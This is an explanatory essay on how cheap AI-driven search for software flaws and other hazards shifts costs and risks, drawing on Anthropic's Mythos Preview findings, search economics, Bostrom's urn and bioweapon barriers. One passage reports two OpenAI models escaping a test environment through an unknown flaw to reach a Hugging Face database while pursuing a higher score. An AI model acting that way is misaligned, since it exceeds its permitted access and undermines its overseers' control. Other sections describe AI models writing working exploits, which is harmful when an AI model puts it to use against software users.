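# Cheap Automated Search and the Discovery of Hazards Nobody Would Have Looked For

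## What a search costs and what changes when it gets cheaper

Automated search means using machines to go through large numbers of possibilities for the few that have some wanted property. Drug companies search libraries of molecules, mathematicians search for proofs, and security researchers search software for flaws. Searches can also turn up hazards, which are facts, flaws or substances that can cause harm once someone knows of them or makes them. A latent hazard is one that nobody has found yet. Many hazards have stayed latent because looking for them cost more than finding them was worth to anybody. AI systems have now made several kinds of search much cheaper, and researchers disagree about the consequences.

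### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. In the weeks before announcing its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the AI company Anthropic had the model search OpenBSD's code for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, that would have let a stranger crash an OpenBSD machine over a network. It has since been fixed.

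The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have bought the flaw for that amount, because nobody knew beforehand which of the thousand runs would find it. Carlini and colleagues write that the figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". The whole campaign, including the failed runs, cost nearly $20,000, and that is the price of the worst flaw for someone who wanted only that one. The campaign also produced several dozen findings, so the price was some hundreds of dollars each for someone who wanted them all.

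Search cost means everything spent on looking, including all the attempts that find nothing. A candidate is one item that a search examines or proposes, such as a molecule, a proof attempt or a suspected software flaw. The hit rate is the share of candidates that prove to be what the searcher wanted. The check is the test that separates real hits from false ones, and its quality varies a great deal. For flaws in how a program handles memory, a standard tool detects the forbidden operation when it happens, so the check is automatic and close to exact. When Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 such reports from an earlier model, every one was real. Logic flaws are harder to check. A login page that admits the wrong person does not crash or trigger a warning from a tool, so somebody has to judge whether the program is doing what its designers meant.

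The $20,000 covers only the runs. Anthropic also hired security contractors to review reports by hand before sending them to maintainers, and their time is part of the search cost too. Anthropic was testing its own model and chose which cases to describe, so the OpenBSD figures give the cost of one successful campaign, not necessarily an average one. A full account would also include whole campaigns that failed. On the Linux kernel, for instance, several thousand scans found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could not turn any of them into a working attack.

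### When a search is worth running

A search is worth running when the expected value of its hits exceeds its cost. Suppose a searcher expects one of 10,000 candidates to be a hit worth $50,000. If generating and checking each candidate costs $20, the search costs $200,000 and nobody runs it. If the price falls 13-fold, to about $1.54 a candidate, the same search costs about $15,400 and the searcher can expect to come out about $34,600 ahead.

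In this example, the target and its value stay the same, and only the price of searching changes. The search breaks even at $5 a candidate, so a fall from $20 to $6 has no visible effect, but a further small drop to below $5 makes the search worth running. This is one reason why results may arrive in bursts even where search costs fall smoothly.

The formal study of such choices owes much to the economist Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), which imagines a searcher, Pandora, facing a row of closed boxes. Each box has its own opening fee and its own odds of holding a prize of a given size. Pandora opens boxes one at a time, pays the fee for each, and keeps only the best prize she has found when she stops. Weitzman showed that she needs just one number for each box, its reservation price. This is the size of a guaranteed prize that would leave her indifferent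 between taking it and opening the box. She should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once her best prize so far beats the reservation price of every box still closed. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) surveys the many later variants.

In the simplest case a box holds either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing, and opening it costs c. Its reservation price is then

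R − c/p.

c/p is the average spending per hit. In the example above it is $20 divided by one in 10,000, or $200,000, which gives a reservation price of minus $150,000. After the price fall, the reservation price rises to $34,600. When all the prizes are equal, the rule is to search next wherever the chance of success per dollar is highest. Anthropic's team did something close to this when it had the model rate how likely each file in a project was to contain a flaw, and then started with the top-rated files. Doubling the hit rate has the same effect as halving the price, since only the ratio of the two matters.

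Weitzman's rule also favours long shots more than one might expect. In his example, a firm can develop one process that will save it either 100 or 55, with even odds, or another that has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The safer process is cheaper and quicker to develop and has the higher expected value, but the firm should try the risky one first because a big win would end the search. Since the formula divides the fee by the odds of success, a given cut in the fee helps the boxes with the poorest odds most. Cheap search should therefore shift attention toward rare, large prizes.

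### How fast the price is falling

The 13-fold figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, scoring 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

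That is the price of a benchmark score, and the price of a search can change quite differently. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The rate of decline also depends on what is measured. They found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that earlier work put the yearly fall at 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and barely over threefold on another. Prices also fall fastest when a score has just been reached, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of ability until competitors catch up. Someone searching for the subtlest flaws may need the newest model and would then pay that premium.

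More importantly, running a model is only part of a search. If $15 of the $20 spent on each candidate pays for generating it and $5 pays for a human check, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI cuts the $15 to $1.15 but leaves the $5 unchanged. The search then costs about $61,500, still more than the $50,000 it is expected to earn, so nobody runs it. How much a fall in the price of AI lowers the cost of a search depends on how much of the checking a machine can do.

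### More searches, new targets, new searchers

Where searching gets cheaper, people search the same targets harder. One example is a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system whose code people had already read carefully for decades. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presents the spike in vulnerability disclosures after Claude Mythos arrived as a sign that AI is finding software flaws at scale. But a count of disclosures doesn't show which came from deeper searches of familiar programs and which came from first searches of obscure ones.

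The first searches may matter more. Human experts are scarce and concentrate on the most valuable targets, which leaves out those that are each worth too little to justify an expert's time. If a flaw in a program is worth $2,000 to whoever finds it, no specialist will spend a month looking, but a $500 search is a good bet, and there may be a great many such programs. Famous software also has neglected parts. In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 17 years and that gave an outsider full control of certain servers. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a model can go through essentially every important file, including those a human expert would skip, assuming someone had already checked them.

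A lower price also lets more people search, since a small firm or a determined individual can afford a few thousand dollars. The drop in the skill required probably matters more. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a serious vulnerability, and by the next morning they had a complete exploit, meaning a working way to use the flaw. They worked for the company that built the model and had early access to it, so their result shows what a novice can do with such a tool but is little evidence of how many novices will have access to one.

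### Diminishing returns

When the price of searching falls 13-fold, the same budget usually buys less than 13 times as many finds. Searchers find the easy ones first and then keep finding them again, so each new find tends to cost more than the last.

Security researchers measured this well before AI models could do the work. Their main tool was fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected more than four years' worth of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines let a fuzzer find the same flaws in half the time, but each additional flaw found in a fixed time took a multiple of the machines needed for the last. If each new flaw requires twice as many machines, cutting the price of a machine to a thirteenth lets the same budget find between three and four more flaws.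 Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by compressing the timeline of recorded runs, many of them six hours long. They assumed that twice the machines try twice the inputs, with no losses in coordination, and they point out that real coordination losses would make new flaws even more expensive to find.

A gentler version of the same effect comes out of a theoretical model from 2026. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, consider a machine that generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass and learns from what it kept. Some finds are easy for the machine to hit on and others are hard. Rank them from easiest to hardest, and assume that the chance of hitting the find at rank j shrinks in proportion to j^−α, with the exponent α greater than 1. Statisticians call this a heavy tail: the chances dwindle slowly enough that plenty of rare finds remain a long way down the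 ranking. Most of the machine's valid output then repeats what it already has. If c is the cost of generating one candidate, the total cost of reaching D different finds grows in proportion to

c × D^α,

and the cost of the next find grows as D^(α−1). A fall in price lowers c and leaves α where it was. The curve moves down but keeps its shape, and any fixed budget still runs into finds it cannot afford.

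How much this matters depends on the exponent α. Avestimehr and colleagues assign values of α to four kinds of mathematics. They call these values "heuristic placeholders", chosen to show how the law behaves and not based on measurements. The last two columns below are calculated from the law.

| α | Field it stands for | Cost of doubling the total finds | Total finds from the same budget after a 13-fold price fall |
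|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Elementary mathematics | 4 times | 3.6 times |
| 1.5 | Competition mathematics | 2.8 times | 5.5 times |
| 1.2 | Research mathematics | 2.3 times | 8.5 times |
| 1.05 | Open problems | 2.1 times | 11.5 times |

Open problems have the mildest exponent, but the first find may still be very expensive, because the exponent describes only how quickly the cost of further finds rises. The law also leaves out the cost of checking. Where checking a candidate costs far more than producing one, the speed of the search depends on how many checks the searcher can afford, and cheaper candidates hardly help.

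With an imperfect check, a larger share of the hits are also false late in a search. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a real new find, and the check passes every real find and 1% of the false candidates. The searcher gets about ten false hits for each true one. Once the easy finds are gone and only one candidate in 10,000 is real and new, the same check gives about a hundred false hits for each true one. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. To keep the share of false hits from rising, the check has to become more exact as the search goes on.

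The measured curve and the theoretical one each describe a single search method, and a new method can start a new curve. FFmpeg, a library for handling video, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Several hundred runs of Mythos Preview, costing roughly $10,000, found a number of important flaws in it. One of the model's finds had been missed by every fuzzer and human reviewer since 2010, though it was not a critical flaw, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily build an attack on it. Fuzzers had been so unlikely to find flaws like this that more machines would have made little difference. The model had different odds because it read the code and reasoned about it. AI has therefore changed both the price of a candidate and the set of finds within reach, but a figure like Epoch AI's measures only the price. In the NOVA model, if a generator has no chance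 of producing a certain find, no fall in price will change that.

### The searcher's gain and everyone else's loss

Pandora, the searcher in Weitzman's model, counts only her own rewards and fees. Weitzman allows in a footnote for a box whose opening might end in "a catastrophic accident", but he counts the accident only as rewards she loses and leaves out harm to other people. This is reasonable for a theory of how a firm should plan its research. When the model is applied to hazards, however, the omission means that the searches people find worth running differ from the searches that do the world good.

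Suppose the $50,000 hit in the earlier example is a vulnerability that the searcher can sell to criminals at that price, and that their victims would then lose $5 million. At $20 a candidate, the search would lose money, so the victims are safe, although nobody set out to protect them. At $1.54 a candidate, the searcher makes $34,600 and the victims lose more than a hundred times as much.

A search can also go unfunded even though it would save users more than it costs. For example, a flaw in a free program might expose each of its million users to a $1 loss if someone exploited it. A $200,000 search would spare them $1 million in total, but no single user would gain more than $1 from it, and a volunteer maintainer does not have $200,000. The search won't happen unless a charity, government or company pays for it, as Anthropic did for OpenBSD. When the cost drops to $15,400, many more of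 these organizations can afford it.

When searches get cheaper, people run more harmful ones and more protective ones, and we can't predict from the rule alone which kind will dominate. That depends on who searches first, what they do with a hit, and how much more work it takes for the hit to have consequences.

### Three views of cheap search

One view is that people were safe from many hazards only because looking for them cost too much, and that cheap search lets attackers profit from the many small targets they used to ignore.

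A second view is that finding hazards was seldom the hard part. In software, for example, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separates the cost of generating candidate flaws from the costs of validating them, assessing their impact, repairing the real ones and handling the reports. Many cheap candidates can raise some of those later costs.

The third view is that cheap search favours those who remove hazards, since they can run the same searches and fix what they find. Carlini and colleagues expect this for software in the long run, after a transition they think may be "tumultuous".

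## The view that expensive search was a safeguard

Most software contains flaws, yet attackers leave most of it alone. In *The End of Security Through Obscurity* (2026), the computer scientist Adam Chlipala attributes this to a shortage of experts. Few people could find serious flaws, and they spent their time on programs where a zero-day would sell for a good price. The rest was safe because it wasn't worth their time. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues in economic terms that the scarcity of expert hours acted as a subsidy to neglected software, and that automated search removes that subsidy.

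### Where the experts spent their hours

Thomas Ptacek (2026) makes the same case in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, after 15 years of finding and exploiting flaws for a living. He recalls when the best people in the trade knew strangely specific facts about how computers draw fonts. They studied this dull subject because font code handles data from strangers, and a flaw in it could help an attacker take over a browser, a valuable and prestigious target. Hardly anyone made a comparable effort for the routers and printers in a regional hospital. A criminal who broke into those might collect a ransom, but a reliable attack on Chrome paid better. Ptacek thinks every IT department in North America has built this calculation into its planning, and that it no longer holds.

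He expects attackers with AI agents to stop picking targets and "just aim at everything". He worries least about Chrome and the main phone systems, since their makers have money and expert staff and can send out fixes automatically. To fix some of the neglected devices, a technician has to drive to the building and press a button.

Some organizations have put the assumption in writing. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, evaluators can pass a product with known, unfixed flaws if they judge that only an attacker above a certain level of ability could use them. They score ability partly by time and expertise. Sistany points out that each such judgement assumes a price for an attacker's hours. Certifiers review a product when it changes or its certificate expires, but not when that price falls.

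There are signs that people now look for flaws in software they used to overlook. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, the journalist Greg Otto (2026) describes finding a real flaw in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. Otto had no coding experience, and the search took six hours with two free AI models. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes publicly proposing a fix for a flaw in a web library for OCaml, a programming language with a fairly small following. Within minutes, he saw strangers testing his own web server for that flaw. These anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but few elite researchers would have chosen to study either program.

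### The arithmetic of small targets

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, turned the idea into a simple model a year before Anthropic's work on OpenBSD, in which Carlini also took part. They consider a criminal group that wants money and has limited staff. An attack is worth

(profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack.

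Suppose each victim yields $10. If finding the flaw and developing the attack costs $50,000, the group needs 5,000 victims to break even. At $1,000, it needs 100. A program with 800 users is safe at the higher cost, however bad its flaws are, because robbing all 800 would bring in only $8,000. At the lower cost, the group makes a profit if it reaches more than one user in eight.

The $10 profit per victim is only an illustration. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attack costing $1,000 would need at least several thousand potential victims, which implies an expected profit of well under a dollar each. A lower profit means that an attack needs more potential victims at either cost, but a 50-fold fall in cost still makes the number needed 50 times smaller.

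Before AI, attackers couldn't save much work by choosing small targets. An attacker has to understand a program before looking for flaws in it, and that takes about as long for a program with a thousand users as for one with a million. According to the paper, a program with 10,000 users takes less work to attack than one with 10 million, since fewer people have tested it, but not a thousand times less. Honest researchers avoided small programs too, because the makers rarely pay for reports and finding a flaw in one earns little recognition.

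To test whether a model could search this long tail, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of which had high-severity flaws. The runs cost $270, or about $14 per confirmed case and $90 per high-severity one, not counting the hours of checking. They still thought such attacks were too expensive to be practical at the time.

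Nearly two-thirds of the alarms were false, which would be a bigger problem for a maintainer than for a criminal. In *Vulnerability Finding*, Adam Shostack (2026) explains that an attacker has to produce a working exploit anyway, and building it also tests whether the alarm is real. A small program may also be more useful to an attacker than its number of users suggests. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that barely maintained components in infrastructure can give an attacker an inconspicuous way into a larger system.

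### Broad attacks and deep ones

Carlini and colleagues call an attack deep if it puts a lot of effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, and broad if it uses one method on millions of people who are each worth little to the attacker. Ransomware is usually broad. It scrambles a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, and it works because nearly everyone wants their files back.

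Many victims have something they would pay a lot to protect, but a criminal would have to read their messages and look through their photos to find it. If a day of reading brings in less than a day's wages, nobody does it, so ordinary people could expect to escape the kind of attention a bank gets. A language model can do the reading, as a test on the archived emails of the energy company Enron showed, and an attack can then target many people and still search each person's files closely. In the paper's formula, profit per victim rises while the cost of finding flaws falls.

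Their 2025 view of what models can do is out of date. They wrote that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, and they couldn't get Claude 3.7 Sonnet to build working attacks on the extensions it had flagged. Within a year, Mythos Preview was finding such flaws and writing exploits for some of them. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go programming language, rates current models as good as almost any security researcher.

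The formula still holds, since it works for any cost. But the authors had expected models to expose small programs and not the best-defended ones, and the cost of searching has now fallen for both. It is less clear how far the cost of a complete attack has fallen. One of the veterans Ptacek consulted expects layered defences to keep exploits difficult even when flaws are easy to find, which fits Anthropic's failure to turn its remote Linux finds into working attacks. Another doubts that models can reproduce techniques nobody has written down, though none of the veterans disagreed about the direction of change.

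### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the worry much more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to caution. Nuclear weapons, for example, turned out to need materials that are very hard to get. Physicists could not have been sure of this before doing the research, and if the materials had been common, a single angry person might have been able to destroy a city.

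Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments can't reliably stop people before they act, no global authority can make states cooperate on the gravest problems, and motives vary so much that somebody would use almost any destructive power. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A flaw in a browser extension would do far less damage. Software resembles Bostrom's urn only in that people may have been safe because nobody had yet found the hazard.

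Cheap search lets people draw balls faster. Suppose one ball in 100,000 is black and people draw 1,000 a year at random. The chance of drawing a black one each year is about 1%. With 13,000 draws a year, it is about 12%. On a fixed budget, diminishing returns would usually keep the increase in draws below 13-fold, but cheap search also brings in new searchers. Because people's motives vary widely, the number of people who can draw matters as well as the number of draws.

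Cheaper search also changes where people look. Until now, they have mostly drawn from the parts of the urn where a find was likely to justify the expense. Cheaper search opens the neglected parts and, by Weitzman's rule, increases the appeal of long shots the most. A long record of harmless draws is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because it describes the parts that were worth searching when search was more expensive. It is also weaker evidence because, if anyone had drawn a black ball, there might be nobody left to keep a record.

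How much this should worry anyone depends on what the urn contains. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that there is a black ball, only that nobody has good grounds for ruling one out. The urn picture also suggests that each ball has a fixed colour, which fits some hazards better than others. The OpenBSD flaw is now harmless on any machine with the maintainers' fix. A simple recipe for a weapon of mass destruction would stay dangerous for as long as anyone remembered it, unless someone found a defence. Bostrom allows for this by recommending that people develop protective technologies early and hold back dangerous ones, so that defences arrive before the dangers. Automated search helps with that if people use it to find protections.

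### What neglect cost

Scarce attention also left flaws unfixed. During the 17 years that the FreeBSD flaw went unnoticed, anyone willing to pay for a search could have found it. The 2025 paper models only attackers who want money, and it assumes that governments mounting sophisticated attacks already have all the resources they need. If so, expensive search gave little protection to anyone a government targeted.

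Security researchers have long distrusted this kind of protection. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, argued that hiding flaws makes repair less likely and exploitation more likely. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, support the conclusion with a game-theoretic model. Good hackers report the flaws they find and bad hackers exploit them. Each hacker chooses a system to examine, or none. Open systems cost nothing to examine and closed ones cost something. If several hackers choose the same system, the chance that hacker i finds the flaw first is

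w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ)),

where s stands for a hacker's skill and w is a weight that grows with skill. Bad hackers tend to gain more from a find, since a stolen database or a ransom can pay far more than a bounty and some professional credit. They are therefore readier to pay the cost of examining a closed system, while good hackers go where looking is free. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaws found first by a bad hacker. A high search cost keeps out some searchers of both kinds, but it keeps out more of the good ones.

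People who see expensive search as a safeguard can accept this result for software that somebody examines, because their claim is about software that nobody examines. Park and Park's formula shows how different the two cases are. When an average of five hackers choose a system, the chance that nobody chooses it is below 1%. When the average is 0.1, that chance is about 90% in a large population. High search costs can therefore endanger a program that attracts a few attackers and still protect one that attracts none. When search becomes cheap, people start examining programs that had been protected this way, and the outcome then depends on who looks first and whether anybody repairs the flaws found.

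The best evidence for this view is that finding a flaw doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Carlini and colleagues reported the extension flaws to the developers, and only one replied and issued a fix. Bruce Schneier (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that much of the software in cameras, refrigerators and industrial equipment has no security team, and some of it can't be updated at all. He is hopeful about new software, but he expects attackers to concentrate on old programs if defenders can find their flaws but can't reliably fix them.

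A latent hazard can also do harm by accident. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1930s, but the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not warn that these gases could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. The gases did their damage without anyone intending it, so ignorance of the danger gave no protection, and an earlier search would only have helped. Software is different because finding a flaw can make matters much worse. A stray input may crash one machine by chance, but an attacker who knows that input can crash every machine running the program.

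Accidents and attacks are also getting harder to tell apart. Sistany describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached a database at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models were pursuing a better score on a test, and nobody had told them to attack anything.

Chlipala doesn't want search to become expensive again. He argues that developers can use the same cheap tools on their code before release, and he recommends mathematical proofs that rule out whole classes of flaw. He leaves older systems for later work. Sistany thinks those systems are the larger part of the problem, because attackers can target them now and replacing them will take about a decade.

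## The view that finding was seldom the hard part

Security teams already know of far more software flaws than attackers use. By the end of 2025, investigators had confirmed attacks on only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published that year, according to a count by the security company VulnCheck that Alfredo Pesoli, Herman Errico and Lorenzo Cavallaro cite in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. One practitioner told Fortune (2026) that people in the field find flaws every day and have "a pile of them that we just don’t fix". The count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers had little time to use flaws published in December. But they would probably have used more than 1% if a shortage of known flaws had been holding them back.

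Attackers can also get in without exploiting a flaw. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro compare two industry reports from 2025. In Verizon's report, intruders exploited a vulnerability in 20% of breaches and abused login credentials in 22%. In the report from Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, the figures were 33% for exploitation and 16% for stolen credentials. Attackers take the reliable route that requires the least money and effort, so making flaws easier to find changes their plans only if the whole attack then requires less than buying a password or fooling an employee.

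### The price of a confirmed finding

Pesoli and Cavallaro work at Bynario and Errico at Vanta, both security companies. They split the cost of a search for vulnerabilities into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T.

C_G is the cost of generating candidate flaws, and C_V is the cost of validating them by reproducing each one and discarding duplicates and false alarms. C_I is the cost of showing a flaw's impact, meaning what an attacker could do with it. C_R is the cost of preparing a fix, with tests and an explanation for reviewers. C_T is the cost of the maintainers' own work in setting priorities, reviewing the fix and shipping it.

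Headlines about cheap AI discovery usually refer to C_G. But a maintainer can't act on a bare suspicion, and a system that produces thousands of wrong suspicions can look very cheap per candidate. The more useful figure is the cost per confirmed finding,

(C_G + C_V) / (N × π),

where N is the number of candidates and π is the hit rate. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates at $20 each, an expert who earns $100 an hour spends two hours checking each one, and 10% turn out to be real. The table shows what happens to the cost when one part of the search improves, and what happens when a cheaper model is also a less accurate one.

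| Case | Generating | Checking | Confirmed findings | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20,000 | $200,000 | 100 | $2,200 |
| Free generation | $0 | $200,000 | 100 | $2,000 |
| Free automatic check | $20,000 | $0 | 100 | $200 |
| Double the hit rate | $20,000 | $200,000 | 200 | $1,100 |
| Free generation, half the hit rate | $0 | $200,000 | 50 | $4,000 |

Even if generating candidates were free, the searcher would save only 9%. A free model that is right half as often would nearly double the total cost.

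All 112 reports that Anthropic sent to Firefox's makers described real faults, but Pesoli and colleagues count only 22 of them as accepted vulnerabilities. Nobody has published what the checking cost. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that it would have added $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability if each report took an expert between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. They estimate that generating the candidates might have cost $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability, and they offer both ranges only as a rough guide.

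The later steps make cheap candidates matter even less. Suppose it takes ten hours to assess the impact of each of the 100 confirmed flaws in the example, and an attacker could use one in ten. The search then costs $320,000 for ten usable flaws, or $32,000 each, and generating candidates for free would lower that only to $30,000. Repair is also difficult. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns against fixes that block one way of exploiting a flaw but leave its cause in place, because an attacker can then reach it by another path. Drug research showed the same pattern earlier, as screening molecules got much cheaper over several decades while the cost of developing each new drug rose.

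### When machines do the later steps

The formula doesn't show which costs will stay high, and AI is lowering several of them. A search for memory flaws, which a standard tool can check, is already closer to the $200 case than the $2,000 one.

Exploits have also become easier to produce. In early 2026, an Anthropic model tried several hundred times to exploit Firefox flaws, at a cost of about $4,000. It produced two crude exploits, which worked only with some of the browser's defences removed. Borah reports in *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that a few months later Mythos Preview turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 working exploits. Robert Joyce, a former cybersecurity chief at the US National Security Agency, stresses in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that the model has advanced in developing and weaponizing exploits as well as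 in discovering flaws. The Internet Governance Project's *AI, Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) adds that such models can presumably write patches too.

This is the most serious objection to the view, because a barrier that consists of expert labour weakens as that labour gets cheaper. But exploits for one set of flaws in one browser don't show that every later step now takes little expert labour. Anthropic calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step" in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. VulnCheck calculated that five months after the launch, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer.

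That bottleneck limits Anthropic, which doesn't want to overwhelm volunteers with false alarms, more than it would limit a criminal, who can discard whatever doesn't work.

### Flaws that everyone can find

A flaw is worth most to an attacker while nobody else knows about it. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Casey Ellis, 2026) defines a flaw's value as the expected payoff from turning it into lasting access for a particular buyer, minus several costs, including the risk that somebody else finds it. That risk rises if millions of people can put the same question to the same model.

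Ondrej Vlcek takes this view furthest in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*. He argues that researchers and defenders using the same model can find whatever an attacker finds with a generic prompt, so the attacker has almost no time to exploit it alone. Vlcek runs AISLE, which sells AI security tools, and the essay ends with an offer of an AISLE code audit.

How much protection this gives depends on how easy the flaw is to find. Suppose 50 other people each run a popular model once on the same program. If the model finds the flaw in one run out of ten, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If it finds the flaw in only one run out of 1,000, that chance is about 95%. A searcher who can pay for thousands of runs may therefore still find flaws that casual users miss.

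Vlcek agrees that rare finds keep their value, and thinks their value is rising. He reports that the highest advertised price for an exploit rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million in 2026, and concludes that discovery is still scarce where it matters. That is nearly the opposite of the view that finding was seldom the hard part. But these prices are for complete, working attacks on heavily defended phones. They cover both the flaws and the work of combining them into something reliable, so they don't show which of the two is scarce. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the trade who attribute the rise to better defences, which make the whole job longer and more complex.

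It is also unclear how much different searchers' finds overlap. Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier's blog, notes that AISLE reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models, which suggests that many people could have made the same finds. But reproducing a find is easier than making it, because the searcher already has a good idea of where to look. Vlcek says that when AISLE compares different tools on the same code, their findings barely overlap. If so, a flaw that one popular model finds easily may stay hidden from people who use another.

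Shared discovery protects users only if somebody fixes the flaw. Vlcek assumes that a flaw every tool can find will be "defended everywhere within days". That may be true of a major browser, but many maintainers have long backlogs of repairs. A broker won't pay much for a flaw that everyone knows, but a criminal can still use it to rob the users of an unrepaired program. Shared discovery may only increase the number of people attacking those users.

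### Skill that documents do not convey

In biology, the case for this view rests on the importance of practical skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves what its sponsors expect, however much they spend. She attributes this largely to the role of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by working and can't fully write down.

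Her main example, described in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers, at an institute in Russia, sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff were professionals with state backing and full instructions, but they could not make the weapon from what they were sent. Success took five years in all. Some of the designers had to come and work alongside the staff, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years of experiments.

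Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that step-by-step advice from an AI system can replace tacit knowledge, because some of that knowledge belongs to one person, who may not be aware of it, and some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. A novice can't tell when the advice is wrong, and even perfect advice doesn't give anyone laboratory skill. She also points out that a dangerous organism is not yet a weapon, and that turning it into one calls for different kinds of expertise. On this account, identifying a harmful agent through automated search is only a small part of making a weapon.

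Such a barrier may slow a programme without stopping it. Lynn Eden notes in a group review of the book, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), that the Soviet Union, though inefficient, went on to produce hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. The history also offers few cases close to the ones people now worry about. The book covers only one terrorist group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which failed to make a working biological weapon despite having far more money and stability than most such groups.

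The barrier can also weaken. In 2016, Eden asked whether the argument would still hold after new gene-editing tools had made a difficult technique much easier. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?*, quotes the president of the RAND Corporation and his co-authors as writing that the barriers are "falling apart", though their example is access to laboratories, not skill. Hiebert also reports that an OpenAI team found GPT-4 only marginally more useful than an internet search for such work, and that later models answered weapons-related questions far better.

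Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says written knowledge was never enough, and better answers are still written knowledge. Laboratory trials with novices therefore test her claim more directly. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems in their experiments. If it does, the barrier will weaken first for people who already have most of the skill, and there are fewer of them than novices.

### Slow adoption, and who can skip it

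Useful technologies often take decades to change how people work, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products that use it, and the slower process of people and organizations learning to use those products. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity still had no visible effect in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. To gain more, they had to redesign whole buildings around the production line, then change how they hired, trained and managed people.

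If AI spreads as gradually as electricity did, people would not immediately be able to use the hazards it helps them find, and there would be time to prepare. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premise, arguing that safety concerns will not make people hold back from advanced AI for decades.

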